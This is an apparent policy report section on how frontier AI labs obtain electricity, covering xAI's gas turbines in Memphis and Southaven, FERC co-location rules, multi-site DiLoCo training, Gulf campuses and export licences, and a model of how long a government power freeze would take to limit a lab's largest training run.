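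The extra $33 per MWh would cost a 1 GW campus about $290 million a year. The data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. At that rate, opening one month earlier would bring in more than $800 million. That figure is revenue, not profit, but the lab's chips lose value whether or not they have power.

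A private power plant needs spare turbines to be reliable. A 1 GW campus needs 40 turbines of 25 MW each. If each one is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, all 40 would be available only 13% of the time. With 48 turbines, the campus would be short of power for about five hours a year. But a break in the gas supply would stop every turbine at once, so a grid connection remains valuable even to a lab with its own plant.

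### Colossus 1 in Memphis

xAI announced its first Memphis data center, later called Colossus 1, on 5 June 2024. It had chosen an empty factory because, according to Elon Musk, constructing a data center from scratch could take up to two years. Pallone (2026), in a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, puts at least 16 turbines with a capacity of 105 MW at the site a week after the announcement.

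Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines by April 2025, and thermal images later that month showed more than 30 of them running, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The center's lawyers represent the NAACP, a civil rights group, against xAI. The company had applied for an air permit in January, but for only 15 turbines.

On 17 June 2025 the lawyers gave notice that they would sue, and xAI then removed the turbines that its application didn't cover. The county health department approved the other 15 on 2 July. In December a local board dismissed an appeal as moot. By then xAI also had its grid supply from the Tennessee Valley Authority, but the turbines had let it start without waiting for the permit or the utility.

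### Colossus 2 and the Southaven plant

The company used the same method on a larger scale for Colossus 2, which is in Memphis but gets power from Southaven, just across the state line. In July 2025 a subsidiary bought a former power plant site in Southaven, and the first turbines arrived within weeks.

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | 18 | Unknown |
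| Early April 2026 | At least 27 | At least 495 MW |
| June 2026 | 60 | At least 1,445 MW |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW |

The April figures come from the NAACP's complaint, and the June capacity comes from the company's court filings. The records conflict for May, when state regulators counted 46 turbines but court exhibits listed 57. Either way, the company added roughly 1.3 GW in about three months, while PJM's current study process alone takes around two years.

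Colossus 2 would need about 1.1 GW, including cooling, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its IT power. The July fleet could therefore have lost a third of its capacity and still supplied the whole campus.

The company didn't get air permits for these turbines because Mississippi's environmental agency said it didn't need them. The turbines sit on trailers, so the agency classed them as mobile and let each run for up to 12 months without a permit. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long. The state kept its exemption even after the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in January 2026 that it regulates even portable turbines as stationary sources, which generally need permits if they are large enough.

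On 30 July 2026, as the first units were about to reach their limit, the state agreed to let 13 of them run until the end of the year. In *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026), SpaceXSI promises to remove all 69 units by July 2027 and replace them with a permanent plant of 41 turbines. The state granted that plant a permit on 10 March 2026. The Southern Environmental Law Center dates the application to 14 January, eight weeks earlier, but the company describes more than seven months of regulatory review.

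The permanent plant's 1.2 GW would barely exceed what Colossus 2 needs now. If three turbines were out of service, the campus would probably have to draw on batteries or the grid, or cut its computing.

### The lawsuit over Southaven

The NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act on 14 April 2026 and asked the court in May to shut down the unpermitted turbines. The Justice Department intervened in June and tried to have the case dismissed, arguing that the suit threatened national security because the Pentagon uses Grok, SpaceXAI's model. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work.

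On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but denied its request to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the act, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* adds that she didn't consider the national security concerns relevant.

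On 30 October she also rejected the company's own motion to dismiss and found that the turbines were not mobile sources (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). Mississippi's agency replied that it was not a party to the case and that the ruling didn't bind it (La Nación, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal her refusal to end the case (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026). The request to shut the turbines down still appears to be pending, almost eight months after the suit began.

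Fines alone may not change the company's behavior. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). Anthropic is paying SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for capacity at the two Colossus sites. One maximum fine a day would be 0.3% of that daily payment. If the court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be $8.6 million a day, or about a fifth of the payment. An order to switch the turbines off would cost the company much more.

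In this dispute the federal government was trying to protect the lab. If it had wanted to slow SpaceXAI, it could have had the EPA enforce the agency's January statement, and Brown's ruling suggests it would have had a strong case. It would still have needed to win before the permanent plant opened.

### Abilene and the plans of other developers

OpenAI's Abilene campus has a grid connection and its own gas plant of about 360 MW, which the developer, Crusoe, has described mainly as backup. The campus would need about 990 MW, including cooling, so the plant could supply a little over a third of that if grid power were cut. OpenAI could probably keep some important work going through a blackout lasting days, but it couldn't run the whole campus off-grid without a much larger plant.

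In early 2026 Cleanview counted 46 American data center projects, with a combined capacity of about 56 GW, whose developers planned to generate their own power. Most of that capacity had not yet been built. The developers planned to rely mostly on gas, and their plans totaled almost twice the capacity of all the gas plants then under construction in the country. Southaven's 1.8 GW would be about 3% of the planned total.

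In March 2026 the White House asked AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" the power for their data centers, in a voluntary pledge that xAI signed. The Texas pause on new grid connections exempted sites that supply their own power. Both policies protect ordinary customers from higher bills or shortages, but they also make labs less dependent on the grid, which a government might later want to use against them.

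### Amazon's direct line at Susquehanna

Co-location gives regulators more control, because the power plant remains part of the grid. In 2024, Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant and planned to take up to 960 MW directly from the plant. The plant's grid agreement allowed 300 MW. When PJM asked FERC to raise this to 480 MW, two utility companies objected that Amazon would benefit from the grid without paying its share, and estimated that this could cost other customers up to $140 million a year.

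FERC rejected the change by two votes to one in November 2024. It said that PJM hadn't shown why this plant needed special terms, and it confirmed the decision in April 2025. Two months later, Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, agreed to deliver the power over the grid instead, and doubled the amount to 1,920 MW.

Because of the refusal, Amazon lost its plan for a direct line and its chance to avoid some grid charges, but it kept the reactor's output. A government that blocked co-location to slow a lab would also have to stop the lab from buying the same power through the grid, where federal law bans undue preference.

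### FERC's new rules for co-location

In December 2025, FERC found PJM's general rules unjust and unreasonable because they didn't make clear what terms applied to a power plant and a neighboring data center. In June 2026, FERC upheld most of that order and filled in many of the details, which National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) summarizes.

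PJM must offer three transmission services in addition to its ordinary firm one:

- Interim service lets a campus connect before the grid upgrades it needs are ready. PJM can interrupt it, and it turns into ordinary firm service when the upgrades are finished.
- Firm contract demand gives the campus a fixed number of megawatts from the grid, which it must not exceed.
- Non-firm contract demand also has a fixed limit, but PJM can cut it before it cuts firm customers. A campus can set its limit at zero.

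Suppose a 1 GW campus beside a gas plant reserves 200 MW of firm contract demand. It pays the firm transmission rate on that 200 MW, but it pays for regulation (keeping supply and demand in balance from moment to moment) and black start (restarting the grid after a collapse) on the full gigawatt. If the gas plant fails, the campus has to shed 800 MW of load or replace it with other on-site power. It must also install equipment that keeps its grid draw within the 200 MW limit. If it exceeds the limit for even one five-minute interval, it pays a penalty for that hour at twice the firm rate. The campus also can't switch to non-firm service for five years.

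FERC also restricted netting, which lets a customer subtract the demand that its own generator meets before PJM calculates its transmission charges. Under the old rules, a 500 MW campus with a 500 MW plant could pay as if it used nothing, even though it would draw on the grid whenever the plant broke down. FERC accepted a netting limit of 50 MW per site, so the same campus would now pay on 450 MW. Projects with contracts in place by 18 December 2025 can keep the old rules until those contracts end.

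These rules make co-location more expensive for some labs but clarify the requirements for all of them. Since April 2026, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, a new plant that will serve a neighboring campus can request a grid connection smaller than its full output, and PJM studies only that smaller amount. This change also helps labs, and a public campus would get the same terms.

The new services have not started. PJM first proposed starting them in June 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date. In November 2026 PJM asked for 16 March 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

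A plant owner who dislikes the terms can disconnect from PJM and serve only the campus. This suits gas plants better than reactors, which need outside power for their safety systems. A state might object because other customers would lose the plant's output.

### What public bodies still control

A lab with its own gas plant still depends on decisions by several levels of government. The federal government controls fewer of those decisions than states and cities do.

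| What the lab needs | Who decides | Whether the federal government could refuse it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gas from a new interstate pipeline | FERC | Yes, but FERC has to judge public need |
| Gas from a pipeline within one state | The state | Usually not |
| Air permit | Usually the state, under federal standards | Partly, through EPA enforcement |
| Water and wastewater | States, cities and local utilities | Usually not |
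| New turbines | Manufacturers, subject to federal priority ratings | It could delay American-made ones |
| Land use | Cities and counties, under state law | Not on private land, without a new law from Congress |
| Power from a neighboring plant | FERC for transmission, states for retail supply | It could refuse some grid arrangements |

The federal government's most direct control over a new site is through its gas supply. A 1 GW campus generating power at 40% efficiency burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, so many sites would need a new pipeline. FERC could refuse to approve an interstate pipeline, but not simply because the customer is a private lab. A lab in Texas can often avoid FERC by using gas that never leaves the state. To stop a plant that already has gas from using it, the president would need emergency powers. A 1978 law lets the president prohibit power plants from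 burning gas during a severe interruption of energy supplies, but losing an AI race wouldn't qualify as such an interruption.

The EPA can sue a plant that lacks a permit and can stop the construction of a large plant that breaks federal rules. It could do little against a lab that installs good pollution controls and waits for its permit. SpaceXAI says it is fitting its mobile turbines with equipment that removes nitrogen oxides.

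Priority ratings are becoming less useful against SpaceX because it has been reducing its dependence on manufacturers with waiting lists. Its share offering documents show almost $3 billion of investment in gas turbines, according to Gizmodo, and Pallone writes that Musk recently spent around $1 billion to buy the owner of a large fleet of mobile turbines. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports that SpaceX now also makes its own turbine blades.

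Water gives cities some bargaining power if they use it early. In Memphis, xAI promised to build a plant that would recycle wastewater for cooling, but city officials never got a binding agreement. The company paused construction of the plant in April 2026 to concentrate on Colossus 2. A city that made its water supply conditional on such a plant could delay the data center if the company stopped building the plant.

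States can impose broader limits. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause large new data centers. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause, but the governor vetoed it. States can also remove local obstacles, as West Virginia did in 2025 when it limited local control over certain data centers that generate their own power. Mississippi has supported SpaceXAI throughout, and its governor warned the federal court that shutting down the turbines could disrupt the state's economy. To use siting against the company, the federal government would have to change the governor's mind or find a federal violation.

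## Spreading training across sites and building abroad

A lab that can't power one huge campus, even with its own turbines, can split a training run among several smaller sites or build in another country. Either choice would weaken a government's control over the lab's power and land. Splitting a run works over fast private fiber, but most of the evidence that it works over slower links comes from small models. A lab that builds abroad still needs American chips, and the US government can refuse to license their export.

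### Training one model at two sites

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In synchronous data-parallel training, every site holds a full copy of the model, and each step works as follows:

1. The sites divide a batch of text between them.
2. Each site calculates from its share how every parameter should change. This set of changes is the gradient.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
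4. Each site applies the average, so the copies stay identical, and starts the next batch.

At every step, each site sends about one number per parameter, and all of them wait for the slowest. For two sites, the exchange takes:

time = parameters × bits per number ÷ link speed + distance × 5 microseconds per km

Suppose two sites 1,000 km apart train a model with 1 trillion parameters and take five seconds to process each batch. At 16 bits per number, each site sends 16 terabits. The signal's travel time adds only 0.005 seconds. The table shows how much longer training takes if the chips sit idle during the exchange.

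| Link speed | Time per exchange | Extra training time, exchanging at every step | Extra training time, exchanging every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 3,200% | 32% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 320% | 3.2% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 32% | 0.3% |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.17 seconds | 3.3% | Under 0.1% |

Bandwidth therefore matters much more than distance. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives prices and capacities at which two pairs of optical fibers could carry 100 terabits per second, and burying the cable for 1,000 km would cost about $53 million. A lab that spends billions on chips could easily afford that.

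### Exchanging less often

The last column of the table shows the appeal of DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains alone for a number of steps, H, and then measures how far its parameters have moved. The sites average these movements:

average change = (1 ÷ number of sites) × sum of (old parameters − new parameters at each site)

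A second calculation, the outer optimizer, updates the shared model using this average and some momentum from earlier rounds. All sites then continue from the updated model. The method cuts traffic by roughly a factor of H, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which reduces quality when they are combined. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss as the method's central limitation.

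A later version sends the model in fragments, so the link carries a steady flow instead of occasional bursts. The newest version, which a Google team describes in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that drops out can copy the current model from another site when it returns.

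This would help a lab that can only get non-firm grid service. If the grid operator cut power to one of eight equal sites, the other seven could continue training. The Google team tested something similar by simulating frequent failures across 1.2 million chips, of which only thousands were real. With the chips in eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop failed chips.

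*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a real test in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a comparison of trained models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with the ordinary one. The team also compressed the exchanged numbers from 16 bits to 4 with almost no loss of quality, but at 2 bits the model's prediction error rose by 32%.

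### How far the evidence goes

The largest run for which the Google team gives full figures trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is 3 × 10²² FLOP, about 3,000 times less than a recent frontier run. The team found that the method improves relative to ordinary training as models and datasets grow, but nobody has shown that this continues over another factor of 3,000. Others have trained larger models with related methods. The team cites Covenant-72B, a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

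Independent groups report weaker results, though at a very small scale. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), researchers trained one small model across three supercomputers, and communication took only 6% of the time. But the model's perplexity, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training at one site (lower is better). The researchers called the value of training across sites "operational rather than competitive".

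Other groups are trying to reduce the waiting or the loss of quality. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly instead of matching them exactly in each round, which keeps the chips busier. *GeoMesh* (2026) reports tests on models of 150 million to 1.1 billion parameters, mostly with a single run of each setup. *ScaleAcross* (2026) studies the network equipment only in emulation.

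Distance can still slow training when sites exchange data more often than in the example above. A five-millisecond delay matters little in a five-second step but is serious in a 20-millisecond one. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation study by researchers at the fiber manufacturer Corning, found that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce how much the chips are used.

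### Epoch AI's 10 GW network

Epoch AI's 2025 study avoids most of these doubts by assuming very fast links and ordinary synchronous training. It places data centers beside 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 km of fiber. Together, the data centers would have 10 GW of power and train a model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days.

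Each batch would contain 1.1 billion tokens and take almost five seconds. Neighboring sites would need links of 6,000 terabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. An exchange would then take 0.22 seconds, so Epoch AI concludes that training would take at most 5% longer, or five extra days. It estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers.

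The result depends on batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated the 1.1-billion-token batch from smaller experiments, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the useful limit were still 63 million, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and the same exchange could lengthen training by about 80%. The lab would then need faster links or a method like DiLoCo.

Power could be a bigger obstacle than the network. The gas plants are idle much of the year because they exist to meet peak demand, and most of them are in PJM's territory, which is already short of capacity. Epoch AI doubts that these plants would be available, but it cites separate research showing that the US grid could supply 76 GW of new data centers if the centers cut their power use for about 22 hours a year.

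Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for it, because a network of sites adds points of failure, engineering work and separate permits. It thinks they will link sites mainly for clusters above 10 GW.

### Microsoft's linked sites

According to GeekWire, Microsoft already operates its large Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, as one system. Converge Digest reports that Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber in the United States for its AI network. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

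That could mean one synchronous training run across both sites, or different parts of a model's development at each. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) fits the second meaning better, because it describes assigning several kinds of work across the network, including initial training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how much a training run slows down when it spans both sites.

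There is some evidence that synchronous runs work across sites at a larger scale than Google's 12-billion-parameter test. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* says Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centers, though it isn't clear how far apart they were.

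### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the model to make successful behavior more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts. Remote sites can generate them without exchanging gradients at every step, because they need only a recent copy of the model and send back mostly text.

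A copy of the trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter is 8 terabits, which takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link. Sending back a billion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, would take 0.3 seconds. If the trainer sent a new copy every half hour, the remote sites could keep working with the old one while the new one arrived, but some attempts would come from a slightly outdated model.

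Epoch AI also expects reinforcement learning to be easier to distribute than initial training. It cites INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained with reinforcement learning on computers in many places. No lab appears to have published a comparison at frontier scale, so the argument is still based more on the small amount of data involved than on experiments. If Epoch is right, a lab could keep one moderately sized campus for the training updates and put most of its other computing wherever it finds power.

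### 25 connections instead of one

A lab could replace one 5 GW campus with 25 sites of 200 MW. One county's refusal would then remove 4% of the project's capacity instead of stopping the whole project. If each application had a 70% chance of success, the lab could apply in 36 places and expect about 25 approvals. Epoch AI notes that requests of 200 MW or more have taken over 55 months to process, so sites slightly below that size may also get power sooner.

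Splitting the campus protects the lab better against local governments than against federal, state or regional rules. FERC still counts a 200 MW site as a large load, and Texas and Pennsylvania apply their special procedures for large loads to much smaller sites. If most of the sites were in PJM's territory, one change to its rules could affect them all. The lab would also need 25 local approvals, many utility contracts and permission to lay fiber across state lines.

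To single out such a lab, a government would have to know which sites were working together. Transformer reports concern that distributed training could make it harder for governments to track who has enough computing power to train frontier models.

Concealment is easier for companies that already have many data centers than for newcomers gathering spare computers over the internet. Epoch AI estimates that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year, but thinks developers using this method are unlikely to assemble frontier amounts of computing power this decade.

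A public project could use the same techniques. It could start with modest amounts of power at several DOE sites and military bases instead of waiting for 2.7 GW at one. A joint project could train one model across campuses in several member countries, so that no single host would control all the project's electricity. But each site would hold a copy of the model, and the project would have to protect every copy from theft.

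### The UAE campus

The largest AI campus planned outside the United States is a 5 GW site in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The US and UAE governments announced it in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as part of OpenAI's data center program.

Reports of Stargate UAE's cost differ. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, puts the 5 GW campus at more than $30 billion, 50% above the first forecast. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone, which is more plausible if the price includes chips.

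In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive at Khazna, which is building the data centers, says workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings within about 12 months of the announcement. He expected to hand over capacity to customers in 2026. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) puts the first phase at 500 MW, but most accounts say 200 MW. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported on 27 October that the first 200 MW were still to come and that progress was unclear, so operating capacity at that point was apparently zero.

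The UAE has to build most of the campus's electricity supply. According to The National, the country used about 173 TWh in 2025, and the full campus would add a quarter to that. Work is under way on a solar plant with batteries, designed to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and on a 1 GW gas plant to supply data centers. State-backed companies plan generation, transmission and much of the demand together, so they can avoid the long waits for power common in the United States.

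The US supplied the chips slowly. Press reports in May 2025 described a plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each would use about 2.7 kW including cooling, for a total of 95 MW, or roughly half of the first 200 MW. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May 2026 that a first batch had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for access to the technology.

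### War and the move to smaller sites

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that included a map and named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

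Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE would probably turn the 5 GW campus into a network of sites across the country. The first phase would continue with added protection. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings, and backup power and cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that details were under continuous review.

The UAE would spread its sites for protection, while an American lab might do so to find power, but both would face the same technical problem. The National warns that splitting clusters can reduce performance and that each site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. Distances within the UAE are only a few hundred kilometers, so dedicated fiber could keep the slowdown small, but guarding a dozen sites would be harder.

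### Norway, Saudi Arabia and India

Other host countries offer different combinations of power, speed and risk. The dates below are those that developers or governments gave when they announced the projects.

| Project | Announced | Planned capacity | Planned date | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | May 2025 | 1 GW, within a 5 GW campus | First 200 MW in 2026 | War, chip licences |
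| Narvik, Norway | July 2025 | 230 MW, possibly 520 MW | 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 | Small size |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | May 2025 | 1.9 GW by 2030 | First sites in 2026 | War, chip licences |
| Google's hub in Visakhapatnam, India | October 2025 | About 1 GW | In stages by 2030 | Slower schedule |

Norway has cheap hydropower and is a NATO ally, but the Narvik site would have less than a tenth of the power that Microsoft plans for Fairwater. Saudi Arabia resembles the UAE in that its state investment fund owns Humain, which got permission in November 2025 to buy as many chips as the UAE's G42. Google planned to spend about $15 billion in India over five years.

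The time from deal to first power was therefore about 17 to 19 months in Norway and the UAE, if their developers kept to the plan. That is much faster than DOE's Paducah site, but the comparison favors the foreign projects because it sets their first buildings against the full Paducah campus, which its developers expect in 2032. SpaceXAI's turbines in Mississippi suggest that a lab that mainly wants speed may not need to leave the United States.

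### Export licences as a check on leaving

The US government's best response to a lab that moves abroad is to control its supply of chips. Under the rules in force in 2025, exporters needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but generally not to Norway or India. The government could quickly extend this requirement to more countries. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply.

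A lab would find a refused export license harder to fight than a refused grid connection, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licensing decisions from most of the procedural rules and court review that apply to other agencies. It could still bring constitutional claims. The lab would also struggle to find substitute chips, because US rules can cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

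Licences work best before the chips are delivered. Once a campus has them, the US can't easily switch them off remotely, but it can withhold new ones. The record capacity for a single site is doubling every seven months. At that rate, a campus that matched the leader and then received no new chips for 14 months would have a quarter of the leader's capacity.

The government can also let the lab build abroad under conditions that preserve some control, such as requiring American operators, guards, inspections or limits on who uses the chips. It could also restrict exports of the model itself. A lab that trains across American and foreign sites has to repeatedly send the parameters, or changes to them, across the border. The withdrawn 2025 rule would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models. A similar rule could block a shared training run even if the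 foreign campus already had its chips.

Investment rules are less useful. US limits on investing abroad are aimed mainly at China, so they wouldn't stop an American lab from building in Norway or Abu Dhabi. The government can review foreign investment in American companies and might use that power to keep a Gulf fund from buying a large stake in a lab, but the lab could still rent a campus the fund owned.

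A government that doesn't control the supply of chips is in a much weaker position. If France tried to hold back a private lab by denying it power, the lab could move its training to the United States or Norway, and France couldn't use chip licences to stop it.

### What each side risks

So far, Washington has treated the Gulf campuses as a way to spread American technology and attract investment. The UAE's ambassador said his country had committed $1.4 trillion to the United States over the next decade. A campus abroad also leaves more grid capacity at home that a public project could use, although the campus's power plants may need turbines from the same few manufacturers that supply plants at home.

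If the government instead drove labs abroad by denying them power, it would lose much of its control over their later work. DOE's emergency electricity orders and American air permits don't apply in Abu Dhabi. The chips would also be harder to bring into a national project. A 5 GW campus of Nvidia's GB200 servers would equal about 4.6 million H100s, or 17% of the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected such a project to pool. The models would also be much closer to the host country's intelligence services than if they were in Texas.

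The labs would also take on new risks. The UAE doesn't allow companies to sign power contracts directly with generators, according to The National, so a lab there depends on the state's utility. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The UAE could probably put its own models first more easily than the US government could at home. The lab would also still need Washington's permission for its next shipment of chips.

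## How much power a state would have to withhold

A frontier lab that can't get new grid power could generate its own, spread its training across sites or build abroad. It could also manage without new power for a while, because its largest training run uses only a fraction of the power it already has. Under current estimates, a complete freeze on new power would take about a year and a half to start limiting the lab's largest run. Blocking half of the new power might never limit it.

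### A model of a freeze

Suppose a lab has 3 GW and uses 20% of it, or 0.6 GW, for its largest run. It wants the largest run to use five times as much computing each year. Chips become about 1.4 times as energy efficient each year, so the run's power has to grow by 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6 times a year. If the government freezes the lab at 3 GW, the lab can still find the 2.1 GW it needs after a year by taking power from its other work. After about 15 months the run needs all 3 GW, and from then on it falls behind schedule. In general:

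time until the freeze binds = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(g ÷ e)

Here s is the share of the lab's power that goes to its largest run, g is the yearly growth in that run's computing, and e is the yearly improvement in chip efficiency. If g is 3 instead of 5, the lab can hold out for about 25 months. The lab's total power doesn't appear in the formula, so a 1 GW lab and a 10 GW lab could hold out equally long.

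These numbers are illustrative and assume that the lab replaces its chips. If its power is frozen, the lab can gain from better chips only by unplugging old ones that may have years of use left. If it replaced none, it would have 12 months when g is 5 and 18 months when g is 3.

### Current estimates

The leading labs are probably already above 3 GW. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. OpenAI put Anthropic at only 3 to 4 GW in an investor memo described in Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, but OpenAI wrote the memo to show that it was ahead.

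OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, which suggests a g of 4. Its plans imply slower growth. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Going from 5.5 GW to 12 GW in a year, with better chips, would roughly triple its computing power.

The share s is harder to estimate. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts research and development at about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. These figures imply that final runs use about 5% of a year's computing. If a single run used all of that in 100 days, it would take 18% of the lab's power during that time. OpenAI trains several models a year, so the true share could be lower.

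With s at 0.2 and g at 4, the freeze starts to limit the largest run after 18 months. If the freeze began in January 2027, the largest run would fall behind in mid-2028, or in early 2029 if g is 3. With s at 0.1 and g at 4, the limit takes effect after 26 months.

### Partial blocks

The table gives the number of months before the largest run falls behind. Except where noted, the lab eventually puts all its power into that run.

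| Case | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new power blocked | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| All new power blocked, but the lab keeps half its power for users | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| New sites blocked, but sites under construction open on time and double the lab's power | 36 | 26 | 22 |
| 90% of new power blocked | 35 | 25 | 21 |
| Half of new power blocked | Never | Never | Never |

Blocking half of the new power doesn't delay the run, because the run needs only 20% of the lab's planned power. The lab still gets half of every planned addition, so it can keep the run on schedule by gradually raising the run's share of its available power from 20% toward 40%. To delay the run at all, the government has to block more than 1 − s of the new power, or 80% in this case.

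The lab would still have less power for experiments and users. If it lost so much business that it also had to scale back its later plans, a half block could eventually work. For example, if its power grew by 93% a year instead of 186%, its largest run would fall behind after about four years.

Exempting sites under construction also makes the freeze much weaker. In spring 2026, OpenAI's seven Stargate sites had over 9 GW planned but only 0.6 GW operating, according to Epoch AI. A government that stopped those sites from switching on would therefore hold back far more power than one that only refused new applications, but it would also face stronger legal claims.

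### What it costs to turn users away

Taking power from users gives the lab about eight more months when g is 4. Cleanview estimates that each megawatt brings in $10 million to $12 million of revenue a year. At that rate, a 5 GW lab that moved 2.5 GW from users to training would give up $25 billion to $30 billion a year. If it did so only during a 100-day training run, it would lose $7 billion to $8 billion, plus any customers who didn't come back. Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $45 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, so stopping all its sales for 100 days would have cost about $12 billion.

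The first cuts would probably cost less than these averages suggest. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to supply it grows 3.4-fold. A lab short of computing power could raise prices and drop its least profitable work. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* notes that developers already complain of rate limits.

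Even a lab that kept its existing customers would grow more slowly if the state froze its power supply. It could serve new demand only through better chips and more efficient software, so many new customers would go elsewhere. The freeze would hurt its revenue well before it delayed its largest training run, and could make investors less willing to fund the next one.

### How much capacity the government would have to control

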